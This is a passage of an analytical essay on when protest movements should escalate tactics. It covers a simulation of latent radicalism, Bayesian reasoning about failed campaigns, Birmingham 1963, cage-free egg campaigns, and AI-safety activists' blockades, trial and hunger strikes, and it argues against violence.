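Finally, everyone's four scores change by amounts taken from the experiments, and everyone decides what to do next. A person stays at home if disidentification is higher than the average of the other three scores. A person switches between conventional and radical tactics if innovation is higher than the average of moralisation and energisation. Then the authority makes its next announcement. Thomas and colleagues ran this process 20 times, for 10,000 steps each time, and averaged the results.

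When the authority announced failure only 20 percent of the time and reinterpretation was easy, a moderate movement survived. At the end, 48 percent of people were inactive sympathisers who favoured conventional tactics, 31 percent were active and alternated between conventional and radical tactics, and 14 percent were active and purely conventional. When the authority announced failure 80 percent of the time and reinterpretation was hard, 79 percent of people became inactive but favoured radical methods, which Thomas and colleagues call latent radicalism. Another 14 percent kept protesting conventionally.

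Latent radicalism emerged only when failure was frequent and people couldn't explain it away. If people could easily reinterpret failure, most kept to conventional tactics even when the authority almost never gave way. In *DIMESim*, a shorter account of later runs, Thomas, Ye and colleagues removed reinterpretation altogether. A moderate movement with mostly active members still formed under a responsive authority, but under an unresponsive one, more than 80 percent became inactive radicals.

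When Thomas and colleagues varied how often protests failed and how easily individuals could reinterpret failure, the share of active radicals in their simulation never rose above 4 percent. This result follows largely from one assumption, so it gives little reason to conclude that frustrated movements go quiet instead of turning to sabotage. In the experiments, people who imagined taking radical action identified less with their group, and the simulation applies that difference again at every step. Using its average values, someone who favours radical tactics loses about 11 points of identification after each failure and about 5 after each success, while someone who favours conventional tactics gains identification either way. Even the most devoted radical would therefore lose all identification within about ten failures in a row and stay at home, unless they changed tactics first. A single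 difference between two groups of readers is poor evidence that real people keep losing identification with their group for years.

The authority's responses also don't depend on what anyone does. Blockades are no more likely than petitions to succeed or provoke a crackdown, so the simulation can't show which tactic works. It doesn't include arrests, a rival movement or new recruits. Its steps have no fixed length. If each were a week, 10,000 steps would last 192 years.

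The simulation can establish only what follows from its rules. It shows that small reactions, repeated often enough, could transform a movement, and that a fall in attendance wouldn't prove that people were content. Thomas and colleagues suggest that latent radicalism explains why mass protests such as those in Tahrir Square seem to start without warning. That is plausible, but the simulation contains no event that could bring everyone back onto the streets. A better test would be to follow real members of a movement for several years and ask both those who stay and those who leave which tactics they would support.

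### How much a year without a win shows

None of this shows whether activists are right to give up on a tactic. An invented example can show how much they learn from failure. A group writes to ministers asking for a ban and starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that letters work. If letters work, the group expects a 20 percent chance of a visible win each year. If they don't, there will be no win.

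After a year without a win, the group should be a little less confident. There was an 80 percent chance of seeing nothing if letters work, and a 100 percent chance if they don't:

0.50 × 0.80 / (0.50 × 0.80 + 0.50 × 1.00) = 0.40 / 0.90 ≈ 0.44

One bad year therefore lowers the group's belief in the tactic from 50 to about 44 percent, which gives it little reason to change course. After five years without a win, the belief falls to about 25 percent, and after ten, to about 10 percent. Persistent failure is evidence against a tactic, but that evidence builds more slowly than it feels to the activists doing the work.

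The group learns even less if results take time or if it hasn't tried very hard. In the table, "too little effort" means the group writes so few letters that, even if letters work, its chance of a win each year is 5 percent.

| Circumstances | Belief that letters work after five years without a win |
|---|---|
| A 20% chance of a win every year | 25% |
| The same, but no win can appear in the first two years | 34% |
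| Too little effort: a 5% chance every year | 44% |
| Too little effort, and no win can appear in the first two years | 46% |

Five years of feeble letter-writing tell the group about as much as one year of doing it properly.

The 20 percent figure may be too high. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, examined 98 issues that lobbyists were working on in Washington and found that 60 percent of the campaigns failed to change policy, despite millions of dollars in spending. Yackee (2010), reviewing the book, reports that policy changed on the other 40 percent of the issues. The Progressive Policy Institute (PPI), a think tank, notes that the study covered only four years and quotes its finding that policy had changed on significantly more issues after four years than after two. If the chance of change was the same every year, it was about 12 percent a year,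 including changes that lobbyists didn't cause. At that rate, five years without a win would lower the letter-writers' belief only to about 35 percent.

Change also tends to come suddenly. Frank Baumgartner, in an interview quoted in Truthdig's *Lobbying Is About Getting Nothing Done*, described "gridlock and successful stalemating of proposals, with occasional breakthroughs". Several years without progress on an issue are normal, even just before a breakthrough.

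When a movement demands something very ambitious, its failure to win is almost no evidence that its approach is wrong. Nobody has agreed to PauseAI's treaty since the group began in 2023. If a good campaign for such a treaty had a 1 percent chance of winning it each year, someone who was 50 percent confident that PauseAI's campaign was good would still be 49 percent confident after three years of failure. The group therefore needs another way to find out whether its approach is wrong.

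Campaigners can learn faster by watching an earlier step in their theory of change. For example, the letter-writers might think there is an 80 percent chance that at least five more MPs will raise the ban in Parliament within a year if letters work, and a 20 percent chance if they don't. If fewer than five do, the group should lower its estimate of the chance that letters work from 50 to 20 percent. The group would learn more from one year of counting speeches than from five years of waiting for a ban. But MPs who raise the ban may still not vote for it, so the group would have to check the later steps as well.

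### Other reasons why a campaign fails

A campaign can fail for reasons that have little to do with its tactic, but the example so far has covered only whether letters work.

A failed campaign may have addressed the wrong people. ControlAI has mostly briefed backbenchers, and if that fails, briefing ministers might still work. Or the campaign may have made the wrong demand. This is the more likely explanation if officials willingly discuss the problem and refuse only the proposed solution. Sometimes the campaigners did the work badly, for example by sending identical letters a week after the vote. Comparing their work with that of a group that used the same tactic and won would help them notice this.

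Bad timing is harder to recognise while it lasts. In *Remaining in or leaving climate activism* (Eklöf, Vestergren and colleagues, 2025), former members of Extinction Rebellion's Swedish branch said its protests hadn't been linked to particular political decisions, and one thought that targeting "the system as a whole" didn't work. Efforts can also fail because too few people take part. When an aide told an Australian PauseAI volunteer that no constituent had ever raised AI, the obvious explanation was that too few had written. A blockade would not have solved that problem, and fewer people are willing to join a blockade than to write.

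It is also possible that no tactic available to the campaigners could have succeeded. While EU law prevented Britain from banning live exports, neither letters nor blockades could have produced a ban.

Campaigners who blame only the tactic for a failure tend to escalate without fixing other problems, such as the wrong target, an unsuitable demand or bad timing. Changing the target or the demand usually takes less effort than escalating, and if it works, they learn that the old tactic was good enough.

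### Why doubt about letters is not evidence for blockades

After a low-effort tactic fails, a more demanding one is often less likely to succeed than it was before, though people naturally think it is more likely. The letter-writers might believe there is a 50 percent chance that their demand is winnable at all. If it is, a year of letters has a 20 percent chance of success and a year of blockades has a 40 percent chance. If it isn't, nothing will work. At the start, the overall chance of success is therefore 10 percent for a year of letters and 20 percent for a year of blockades.

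After five years of failed letters, the chance that the demand is winnable has fallen to about 25 percent. A year of blockades now has a 10 percent chance of success, and a year of letters 5 percent. Blockades are still twice as likely to work, but their advantage has halved from ten percentage points to five. They would still cause as many arrests, as much delay to other people and as great a risk of backlash as before, so on these assumptions the failure of the letters has weakened the case for blockades.

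Someone in the group will object that ministers can ignore letters without consequence but can't do the same with a blockade. This can be true, and the failure of letters is then evidence about which tactics work. To account for this, the group could start with three equally likely possibilities: letters and blockades can both win, only blockades can win, or nothing can. Five years of failed letters raise the chance that only blockades can win and the chance that nothing can, each from 33 to 43 percent, because failed letters are equally likely in both cases. The overall chance that blockades can win falls from 67 to 57 percent.

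The group needs evidence about blockades to tell whether only blockades work or nothing does. It could look at how these ministers have responded to disruption before, or at what happened to similar campaigns that used it, including those that lost. People may have moral reasons to escalate that don't depend on this evidence, but the petition's failure alone doesn't show that the blockade will work.

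### When every setback counts as progress

Activists can also make the opposite mistake of treating every failure as some other kind of success. Eklöf and colleagues interviewed 13 current and 13 former members of Extinction Rebellion Sweden in 2022. Both groups had doubts about whether the protests worked. Those who stayed had mostly changed what they expected. Some no longer saw mass mobilisation as the main goal and pointed instead to raised awareness or newly active supporters. Others still wanted mass mobilisation but thought it might take decades. Some felt a moral duty to act, which made the results matter less to them. Those who left were more likely to say the protests had stopped growing.

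The people who stayed may have been right, since awareness and recruits are real gains and past movements did wait a long time. Eklöf and colleagues cite research suggesting that experienced activists reinterpret results partly to balance several aims and stay motivated, and shouldn't be dismissed as hiding from failure. But they also cite a warning that this habit can cause stagnation and discourage new tactics.

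The simulation makes reinterpreting failure look safer than it is. No tactic in it is better than any other, so people who explain away a defeat keep their movement going and lose nothing by it. A real movement that does the same can spend ten years on a tactic that doesn't work.

Campaigners can more easily tell partial progress from consolation if they named their goal beforehand. *The Psychology of Effective Activism* (Gulliver, Wibisono and colleagues, 2021) lists seven things a movement may be trying to do short of winning: raise awareness, build sympathy, turn sympathy into intentions, turn intentions into actions, keep the group going, build coalitions, and avoid provoking opponents to organise. With so many possible goals, almost any campaign will have advanced on one of them. A group that set out to recruit 20 MPs and recruited 12 has made progress, but if it recruited none and then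 decides that its real achievement was becoming closer-knit, it has learned nothing about recruiting MPs.

Agreement among members is weak evidence that a tactic works, because members influence one another and doubters leave. In a group of 100 people, 50 might think the current tactic works. If 30 of the other 50 leave, 71 percent of the remaining members believe in it, even though nobody has changed their mind and the tactic has achieved nothing new. A group that wants to know whether it is failing should ask the people who left. Many will have left for other reasons, as the Swedish activists did because of exhaustion, personal conflicts or the pandemic, but some will have criticisms of the targets and timing that the group can check.

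## Choosing whether to escalate

Campaigners who have ruled out a bad target, a bad demand and bad timing still have to decide whether the benefits of a harsher tactic would outweigh the harms. Two campaigns are useful models because they raised pressure in stages and are well documented. One is the civil rights campaign in Birmingham, Alabama, in 1963, and the other is the campaign animal welfare groups have run since the 2000s to stop food companies buying eggs from caged hens.

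### Birmingham in 1963

In April 1963 Martin Luther King was in jail in Birmingham for defying a court order against marches. There he read a statement by eight clergymen who called the protests "unwise and untimely". King replied in *Letter from Birmingham Jail* (1963) that any nonviolent campaign has four basic steps: collecting the facts to determine whether injustice exists, negotiation, self-purification and direct action.

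The facts, in King's account, included thorough segregation, police brutality and more unsolved bombings of Black homes and churches than in any other American city. In negotiations in September 1962, downtown merchants promised, among other things, to take down their stores' racial signs. In return, Fred Shuttlesworth, who led the local movement, suspended demonstrations. Months later the signs were still up. For self-purification, volunteers held workshops where they asked themselves whether they could take blows without hitting back and endure jail.

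Direct action, in the form of sit-ins, marches and a boycott, came only after that. King's organisation, the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, planned it for Easter, the busiest shopping season after Christmas, when a boycott would hurt merchants most. It then postponed the protests until after a mayoral run-off so that nobody could use them to distract voters from the issues. King intended direct action to create so much tension that a city which had refused to negotiate would have to.

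King had recently tried and failed to end segregation across the whole city of Albany, Georgia. In Birmingham, according to Bhamwiki's *Birmingham Campaign*, the organisers made narrower demands, concentrating on a few concrete goals downtown. Merchants were a sensible target because they could take down segregation signs and hire Black staff, and stood to lose customers if they didn't. But they couldn't deliver everything. Two years earlier, according to EBSCO, a reference publisher, a group of business people had agreed to obey a court order to desegregate the city's parks, but Eugene "Bull" Connor, the commissioner of public safety, thwarted them by closing the parks.

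The escalation was less orderly than the four steps suggest. According to Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Birmingham Campaign of 1963*, the sit-ins began on 3 April, but Connor's police made polite arrests, reporters found nothing to write about and the campaign floundered. After police set dogs on a crowd of bystanders, the leaders switched to marches that would attract cameras, but few people joined. Swarthmore College's *African Americans campaign for equal accommodations, Birmingham, Alabama, USA, 1963* reports that usually fewer than 30 people were willing to risk arrest. By the end of April the campaign was close to defeat, and on 2 May its organisers sent out schoolchildren. Connor arrested hundreds of them and ran short of jail space, and the next day he had firemen turn hoses on the marchers. Newspapers printed the photographs, President Kennedy sent an official to arrange talks, and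 on 10 May the campaign's leaders announced a truce.

Some scholars think the leaders planned from the start to provoke Connor into violence. The Encyclopedia of Alabama rejects this view. If the encyclopedia is right, the step that worked was improvised to save a failing campaign. That step also put children in danger, and both Malcolm X and Kennedy criticised it.

The campaigners won modest local concessions. The demands below are from Swarthmore College's list, and the terms are from Swarthmore's account and Bhamwiki's *Birmingham Truce*.

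| Demand | What the truce provided |
|---|---|
| Desegregate lunch counters and other facilities in downtown stores | Fitting rooms within 3 days; signs down within 30 days, and a start on lunch counters within 60, of a court ruling on who governed the city |
| Fair hiring in those stores | A hiring programme, including at least one salesperson or cashier |
| Drop charges against people arrested at sit-ins | Release on bond or on a promise to appear |
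| Fair hiring by the city | Nothing |
| Reopen the parks and playgrounds | Nothing |
| A biracial group to plan school desegregation | A committee on race and employment |

Swarthmore College gives this campaign five points out of six for achieving its demands, which seems generous because the campaign won nothing on the two demands that only the city could grant. King at one point agreed to call off the protests without any real concessions, and the terms improved because Shuttlesworth held out.

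The larger gain was national, as the protests and the reaction to them pushed Kennedy to propose what became the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Birmingham desegregated completely only after that. The harm also went beyond the organisers' own arrests and injuries. Bombers struck the campaign's motel and the home of King's brother soon after the truce, and in September Klansmen killed four girls at a Black church. King had already answered the charge that peaceful protest is to blame for such violence by comparing it to condemning a robbed man for having had money. He was right about blame, but a group deciding what to do next still has to consider the violence it can foresee, whoever commits it.

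### Cage-free eggs

The animal groups' method was closer to a real escalation ladder. *Why Are US Corporate Cage-Free Campaigns Succeeding?* (Bollard, 2017) describes it from the viewpoint of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded much of it. Most of the big American groups agreed on a single demand, an end to battery cages. They began by getting to know a company's decision-makers privately, helping its buyers work out a policy, and praising the company in the trade press when it did well. If a company refused or wouldn't meet them, they tried to show it the plan for the campaign they were about to launch. Many companies committed at that point.

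Companies that didn't make a pledge faced petitions, critical comments on their Facebook pages, videos of hens in their supply chains and protests outside their stores. To press the most stubborn companies, campaigners bought advertisements around their headquarters and sometimes on television, or got celebrities such as Brad Pitt to write to them. Campaigners also targeted one sector at a time, so that each pledge put pressure on the company's direct competitors.

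Once a company committed, the campaign against it ended. Tyler Johnston, an animal welfare campaigner who later moved into AI, defends this rule using the example of the fast-food chain Popeyes. Popeyes probably still had animal abuse in its supply chain after it conceded. But if campaigners had responded by demanding more, they would have sent the message "We'll punish you even if you make progress," and other companies would have seen no point in conceding.

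More than 200 American companies, including the 25 largest grocers, made pledges in about two years. Bollard is confident that they wouldn't have made them without the campaigns, but adds that much or all of the later success may have been inevitable after the first few pledges. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice*, a 2026 review by a group that does research for animal advocates, gives a more cautious assessment. Pledges often came directly after a campaign and stopped when campaigning paused, which suggests that the campaigns caused them. But states were also passing laws against cages, and nobody has a full record of which companies campaigners approached, when and how.

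Companies also don't always keep their pledges. By February 2026 they had fulfilled 93 percent of the cage-free pledges with a 2024 deadline, but only 64 percent of all those due by the end of 2025. The 64 percent includes older pledges, so the rate for those due in 2025 must be lower. If about the same number were due before 2025 as during it, and companies kept 93 percent of the earlier ones, they kept only about 35 percent of the 2025 ones. These figures give a small café chain the same weight as a supermarket, so the share of American hens living outside cages is a better measure of what campaigners wanted. That share rose from 6 percent in 2015 to 46 percent, far short of the 75 percent that one researcher estimated the pledges required.

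Many of the same groups also ask companies to sign the Better Chicken Commitment, a set of five standards for chickens raised for meat. Companies had fulfilled 6 percent of the pledges due by 2025. This campaign is newer, which explains some of the gap with cage-free pledges. But its standards also include slower-growing breeds, which cost more to raise, whereas going cage-free means changing a single ingredient. Companies made both kinds of pledge under similar pressure, but mostly kept the cheaper, simpler ones.

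Campaigners have escalated again when companies broke their promises. Kroger pledged to go cage-free in 2016 after a major campaign, and *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare*, by Humane World for Animals, reports that the company missed its 2025 deadline. In June, The Humane League's *Kroger-Owned Premium Grocer, Harris Teeter, Faces National Pressure and Public Accountability Campaign* (2026) announced an escalation against one of Kroger's chains. A similar campaign got another grocer, Ahold Delhaize, to recommit, but with a deadline of 2032 instead of 2025. Even companies that commit willingly can back away from their pledges. Bollard named Unilever among the socially responsible firms that pledged early, and The Humane League's *TELL CORPORATE EXECS* now lists it among six brands "walking away from their cage-free commitments". So campaigners can end the public pressure when a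 company signs a pledge, but someone has to keep checking that the company is honoring it.

### Which of these conditions hold for AI

Advocates could use escalation against grocers because the grocers were able to grant the demand and could afford to, believed that refusing would bring something worse, and knew that agreeing would end the pressure. Birmingham's merchants were in roughly the same position.

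Whether the target can afford to concede matters most in campaigns against AI companies. A company will usually give way when it expects resisting to cost more than agreeing. In a made-up example, a grocer that would pay $4 million a year more for eggs should concede to a campaign likely to cost it $6 million a year in lost sales and staff time. If a six-month pause would cost an AI company $20 billion, the same campaign would give it almost no reason to agree.

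Competition can also make AI companies easier to pressure, because even a few weeks' delay seriously hurts a company in a race. But campaigners would have to be able to cause the delay, and the race also makes conceding more damaging. In the egg campaigns, competition clearly helped the campaigners. Open Philanthropy's *How the Open Wing Alliance has helped free hundreds of millions* describes how an international coalition used each company's commitment as leverage against its competitors. When one grocer went cage-free, refusing became more embarrassing for the next. But an AI company that stops training new models gives its rivals a chance to take its customers, so the next company has less reason to follow.

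The conditional pause is an attempt to solve this problem. A company gives up little today by promising to pause if its competitors do, but the promise also changes little until they make it too and someone can check that they have stopped. A company can also meet demands for outside testing or published safety results on its own, at limited cost. These demands need to be as specific as "no eggs from caged hens", though, because nobody could show that a company had broken a promise to develop AI responsibly.

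AI campaigners also lack a convincing next step. A group that can bring out 300 marchers can't credibly threaten a company with a mass boycott. Employees have more leverage because a company can't easily replace them, and Google's staff had some success opposing Project Maven.

No government can make a treaty alone, so a campaign that demands one from a single government has no clear point at which to stop. It could instead ask the government to propose talks by a set date, or to pay for research on how to verify a pause. A minister can do either, and the campaigners will know whether the minister has done it. Their next step would have to be threatening the government's seats, which requires voters who care enough about AI to switch parties.

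Birmingham is a partial exception to this. The campaign's greatest achievement was a federal law, which was not among its six demands, and the federal government was not its formal target. Campaigners can win more than they asked for when a crisis draws in someone more powerful than their target. But in Birmingham this depended on Connor losing his restraint, which the authorities in Albany had not done.

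### Arguments for escalating

Activists most often justify escalation as a last resort. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls argued that people may consider civil disobedience once they have appealed to the majority in good faith by normal means and failed. He didn't require them to exhaust every legal option, since they could always repeat the same appeals. Critics such as Robin Celikates think Rawls's conditions still exclude too much, including much protest against economic inequality. Defenders reply that Rawls meant the conditions only for a nearly just society, in which people have a duty to obey the law.

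Birmingham shows how hard it is to tell whether escalation is a last resort. King wrote that the city had left Black residents "with no alternative". But Alabama News Center (2023) recounts that just before King arrived, the Black businessman A. G. Gaston was negotiating with officials and merchants over phased desegregation. Gaston opposed the protests because they would give Connor free rein to retaliate. King could argue that merchants had already broken one promise, though Gaston could reply that a less extreme mayor had just won the election. Nobody knows what the talks would have produced without the protests.

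In any case, the last-resort argument can at most show that campaigners are allowed to escalate, not that the next tactic will work.

Urgency is a better argument to escalate for people who think AI could soon slip out of human control, because they can't wait 50 years as the live-export campaigners did. King made a similar case when he wrote that "Wait" had almost always meant "Never". How much urgency matters depends on how sure the campaigners are of the deadline. For example, a group might have to choose between lobbying, which has a 30 percent chance of success but needs five years, and blockades, which have a 6 percent chance of success within a year but would end the lobbying. Blockades are the better choice if the deadline is two years away, because lobbying would take too long, but otherwise lobbying is five times as likely to succeed. The group should switch to blockades only if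 it is more than 80 percent sure of the two-year deadline, because at 80 percent lobbying also has a 6 percent chance of success (0.20 × 30 percent).

A deadline also leaves less time to repair a mistake, and it favours fast tactics, which needn't be harsh. Fifty phone calls to a legislator the day before a vote are quicker to organise than a blockade. King was impatient, but he repeatedly postponed the Birmingham protests when waiting seemed likely to help.

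Other activists value actions that require personal sacrifice because these show that they mean what they say. Few people go to jail for a cause they don't believe in, whereas signing a petition takes little commitment. King thought that openly accepting imprisonment could arouse a community's conscience and also showed respect for law. On the standard account, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* (2007), protesters show fidelity to the rule of law by being willing to accept the legal consequences.

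Risking arrest helps campaigners if officials doubt their sincerity, but officials often doubt something else, such as whether the danger is real or whether many voters care. An arrest can't show that the danger is real, since sincere people are often wrong. Their conviction may not be selfless either. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* reports that some scholars point to people who break the law to keep a new highway out of their own neighbourhood. A risky tactic can also make it look as if few voters care, because fewer people take part. When fewer than 30 people in Birmingham would risk arrest, city officials could see how weak the campaign was.

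A simpler argument for escalating is that if a target loses nothing by ignoring requests, campaigners can make it lose something. The Easter boycott did this well because the merchants bore the loss and could end it by agreeing. Blocking a motorway is a poor way to do it because it mostly disrupts drivers, who can't grant the demand. Even a well-aimed campaign may fail if the company fears that giving in will invite another. The company may then spend far more on resisting than conceding would cost, and campaigners can reduce that fear only by having a record of stopping when they said they would.

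Finally, campaigners may escalate to punish a broken promise. Remmelt Ellen, an organiser in the AI-safety community, argued for doing so against OpenAI. In Ellen's account, the company recruited researchers as a nonprofit on the promise of safe AI, then pushed out its safety researchers and turned itself into a business. Ellen argued that letting this pass would show executives they could get away with it. Ellen proposed lawful actions, such as public criticism, lawsuits, briefings for officials and demonstrations of a model's faults, and warned against smear campaigns.

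Punishing broken promises makes sense in principle, but a broken promise does a company little harm unless somebody publicises it. In a survey cited by Faunalytics, 46 percent of one American grocer's customers said they would definitely or probably shop elsewhere if it broke a cage-free promise. In another survey, however, 56 percent of egg buyers didn't know whether their grocery stores had a cage-free policy.

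Ellen hoped the punishment would force OpenAI to shrink, and thought this might set off a crash across the industry. But a company can't satisfy campaigners who want it to fail, so the threat gives it no reason to behave better. Punishing only companies that made promises also gives their rivals a reason to make none. The argument for punishment is stronger where the promise was specific and the company can still keep it, as with the signs in Birmingham's stores. Campaigners could then ask an AI company to restore a particular commitment by a set date, and stop punishing it once it does.

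### A rule for the decision

These arguments are all about whether a harsher tactic would help or would be fair. A group still has to compare the help with the harm. One way is to escalate only if

p₁ − p₀ > P + B + A + O

Here p₁ is the chance of success with the new tactic, and p₀ is the chance with the best milder alternative, which may be one the group hasn't tried yet. P is the extra harm to participants, B the harm to bystanders, A the harm to allied groups, and O the value of the options the group would lose. All six are measured in percentage points of the chance of success. To convert the arrests and delays to this unit, the group asks how much extra chance of success would be just enough to justify them.

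In this invented example, a protest group has a 5 percent chance of winning a law this year with marches and a 9 percent chance with blockades. The group decides that a gain of more than 2 percentage points would justify the arrests and the disruption to the public. An allied policy organisation, which meets ministers privately, has a separate 20 percent chance of winning the same law.

| | Marches | Blockades, ally unaffected | Blockades, ally harmed |
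|---|---|---|---|
| The group's chance | 5% | 9% | 9% |
| The ally's chance | 20% | 20% | 14% |
| Chance that at least one wins | 24% | 27.2% | 21.7% |
| Change from marches | | +3.2 points | −2.3 points |
| After subtracting 2 points for harm to people | | +1.2 points | −4.3 points |

The chance that the group or its ally wins is 100 percent minus the chance that both fail, which for marches is 1 − 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.24. If blockades don't affect the ally, the group should escalate. If ministers respond to the blockades by cancelling meetings and the ally's chance drops from 20 to 14 percent, the group should not escalate, even though its own chance has nearly doubled. The blockades stop being worthwhile once the ally's chance falls by more than about 1.3 percentage points.

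The ally's chance might also rise, through the radical flank effect, and if it rose to 22 percent the case for blockades would be much stronger. Nobody can measure these chances to the nearest percentage point, but by estimating them the group learns that its decision depends on the ally, which it could easily have left out. The group should ask the ally what effect it expects, bearing in mind that people who work privately with ministers tend to dislike blockades anyway.

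The sum is also correct only if the two groups' chances are independent, and it doesn't account for who bears the harm. A group might reasonably give harm to bystanders extra weight, or refuse to impose some kinds of harm at all.

Groups can easily overlook the options they lose by escalating, because the loss has no immediate effect. A group that breaks off talks can't count on restarting them, and a volunteer with a criminal record may be unable to take a government job later. If a minister has promised an answer in three months and a blockade will still be possible then, the group loses only three months by waiting, and may learn that it doesn't need the blockade. Waiting can also close off options. A boycott planned for Easter is less useful in June, and an amendment is no use after the bill has passed.

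### Why violence is not the next step

*John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, a published extract, describes a spectrum of dissent that runs from legal demonstrations to militant action and organised resistance. Rawls defined civil disobedience as public, nonviolent and conscientious, and most later theorists have kept nonviolence at least as the standard case. On this view, escalating from civil disobedience to attacking people changes the aim of a protest from appealing to other citizens to frightening or coercing them.

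Movements also have practical reasons to avoid threats and violence. Threats give a target grounds to call the police instead of negotiating, give the public grounds to side with the target, and expose every peaceful member to suspicion. Campaigners can't reverse a death if they were wrong about the danger or the person responsible. Some experienced activists consider even property damage pointless. Open Philanthropy's *A Case Study on Corporate Campaigns for Farm Animal Welfare* (2025) reports that Aaron Ross of the Humane League concluded that "smashing a window was not going to stop factory farming" and started meeting executives, dressed in a suit.

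Birmingham's history complicates the practical case. Bhamwiki argues that the prospect of widespread rioting, more than sympathy for the children, moved the Kennedy administration to push for the Civil Rights Act. King warned in his letter that millions of Black Americans would turn to black nationalism if white people dismissed nonviolent protest. So fear of violence may have helped a movement that rejected it. But the riots followed bombings by segregationists and coincided with peaceful demonstrations across the country and embarrassment abroad, so nobody can separate the effects of each. Later riots seem to have reduced votes for the movement's allies.

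Rawls also allowed an exception for militant action and other kinds of resistance. *John Rawls and militant resistance as an unexplored category* quotes his remark that they are "surely justified" in certain circumstances, though he declined to examine those cases. Militant resistance in this sense rejects the political system as a whole, so it is a poor precedent for people who can vote, publish, sue and meet legislators, and who want that system to pass a law.

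Campaigners who believe that human extinction is at stake have a further reason to rule out violence before weighing harms and benefits. If success is worth billions of lives, even a tiny imagined increase in its chance will outweigh any harm to a few people. Frightened people who have lost repeatedly could then justify almost anything with a guess that nobody can check. A group that treats violence as only a very serious harm to be weighed will be open to that argument every time a milder tactic fails.

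## How some AI-safety activists turned to blockades and hunger strikes

In 2024, PauseAI US split with activists Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter because they wanted to use civil disobedience, which the group bars. Its leader, Holly Elmore, told Goldman, "I kicked them out." The two men founded Stop AI, which soon began blocking the doors of OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco.

The groups also have different goals. PauseAI would let development resume once people know how to do it safely. According to *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026), Stop AI wants a permanent international ban on AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental tasks.

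### The blockades at OpenAI

Reichstadter had been protesting this way for years. In 2022 he went on a two-week hunger strike over climate change outside the Miami-Dade County mayor's offices. That June he spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. He said then that civil resistance was the fastest way to get radical change. Stop AI similarly argues on its website that nonviolent movements can reach their goals quickly when enough people cooperate.

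Stop AI never had many members. About 20 came to a press conference on the day one of them first went on trial in San Francisco. Extinction Rebellion, which took a similar approach, drew thousands within weeks of its first protest. The history of large nonviolent movements is therefore weak evidence of what a blockade by a handful of people can do.

Some activists also see civil disobedience as the natural next step when nobody listens. *The case for civil disobedience for the AI movement* describes a sequence in which researchers and campaigners warn of a danger, are ignored, turn to demonstrations, and finally take direct action against whoever they think is causing the harm. Stop AI moved through this sequence quickly. PauseAI was only about 17 months old when the blockades began in October 2024, so activists had not tried lawful protest for long.

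Stop AI relied more on urgency. According to KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*, the group argued that people have a "right of necessity" to take nonviolent action against an imminent threat to their lives. It also claimed, in the same report, that the blockades, which ran until February 2025, won worldwide attention and led to a subpoena for Sam Altman.

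The subpoena made national headlines in November 2025, when an investigator for the defence walked on stage to serve it while Altman was speaking at a San Francisco theatre. Stop AI announced that for the first time a jury of ordinary people would be asked about the threat of extinction. A court quashed the subpoena the next month. By then the blockades had led to arrests, a criminal case and some publicity, but nobody has shown that they delayed OpenAI's work.

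### The trial of Wynd Kaufmyn

On Saturday, 22 February 2025, a group of protesters, including Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher in her sixties, locked OpenAI's front door and sat down in front of it. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*, police told them they could keep protesting if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. They refused, and the police cited them. The blockade probably interrupted less work than it would have on a weekday.

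Prosecutors charged Kaufmyn, Reichstadter and Kirchner with misdemeanours, and Kaufmyn was the first to face trial. Her lawyer planned to argue necessity, which Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* describes as a defence for illegal conduct that prevented a more serious harm. Kaufmyn hoped this would let the defence call Altman after all, and expected the trial to last about ten days if the judge allowed it.

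The necessity defence was difficult from the start. Courts generally require that the harm was imminent, that the defendant had no reasonable lawful alternative, and that the act had some prospect of preventing the harm. Kaufmyn could have protested from the sidewalk, and blocking one door for part of a Saturday would not prevent human extinction. Stop AI mainly hoped that the blockade and the trial would alert the public. Kaufmyn told Gazetteer SF, "I'm just focused on getting the message out." That is a reasonable aim for a protest but a weak basis for a necessity defence, because the blockade would help only if other people acted on the message.

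In 2026 the jury convicted Kaufmyn on four counts, including trespassing and unlawful assembly. ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), an Israeli report, says the jurors weren't persuaded that her fear justified breaking the law. That suggests they considered the argument, though the prosecutor's statement doesn't mention a necessity defence. She received a 14-day jail sentence. *At 69, she’s the first person jailed for protesting AI* (Shugerman, 2026) describes her preparing on her 69th birthday to surrender the next morning, 14 August, almost 18 months after the blockade.

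Kaufmyn seems to have been the first to serve a sentence, though officers had already booked Reichstadter into the county jail in December 2025 for allegedly breaking an order to stay away from OpenAI.

Her punishment attracted much more coverage than the start of her trial. Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet that came to the press conference after an emailed invitation. When she went to jail, the story reached Israel and the Middle Eastern news site Al Bawaba, which published *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026). This fits the argument that personal sacrifice wins attention. However, the headlines were mostly about her age and the novelty of the sentence, and nobody seems to have measured whether the coverage made readers more worried about AI.

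Four days before Kaufmyn surrendered, 13 students used a similar tactic, occupying OpenAI's lobbying office in Washington for two hours (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*). Like the blockades, the occupation led to arrests and news stories but no reported concession from the company.

### The hunger strikes of September 2025

Reichstadter left Stop AI in August 2025 after internal disputes, though Stop AI says it removed him. On 1 September he put a folding chair outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters and stopped eating. According to the San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025), he demanded that Anthropic stop endangering lives by developing AI and use its resources to end the global race through international negotiations. He also demanded that Dario Amodei explain what gave him the right to risk other people's lives.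 He left a letter asking Amodei for a meeting and said he would keep fasting until he got one.

Michaël Trazzi began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London on 5 September, and Denys Sheremet flew in from Amsterdam to join him. They asked for much less, only that Demis Hassabis publicly commit DeepMind to a conditional pause. Trazzi told Dazed he had looked for a demand that Hassabis might actually agree to within a couple of weeks and that would make the world better.

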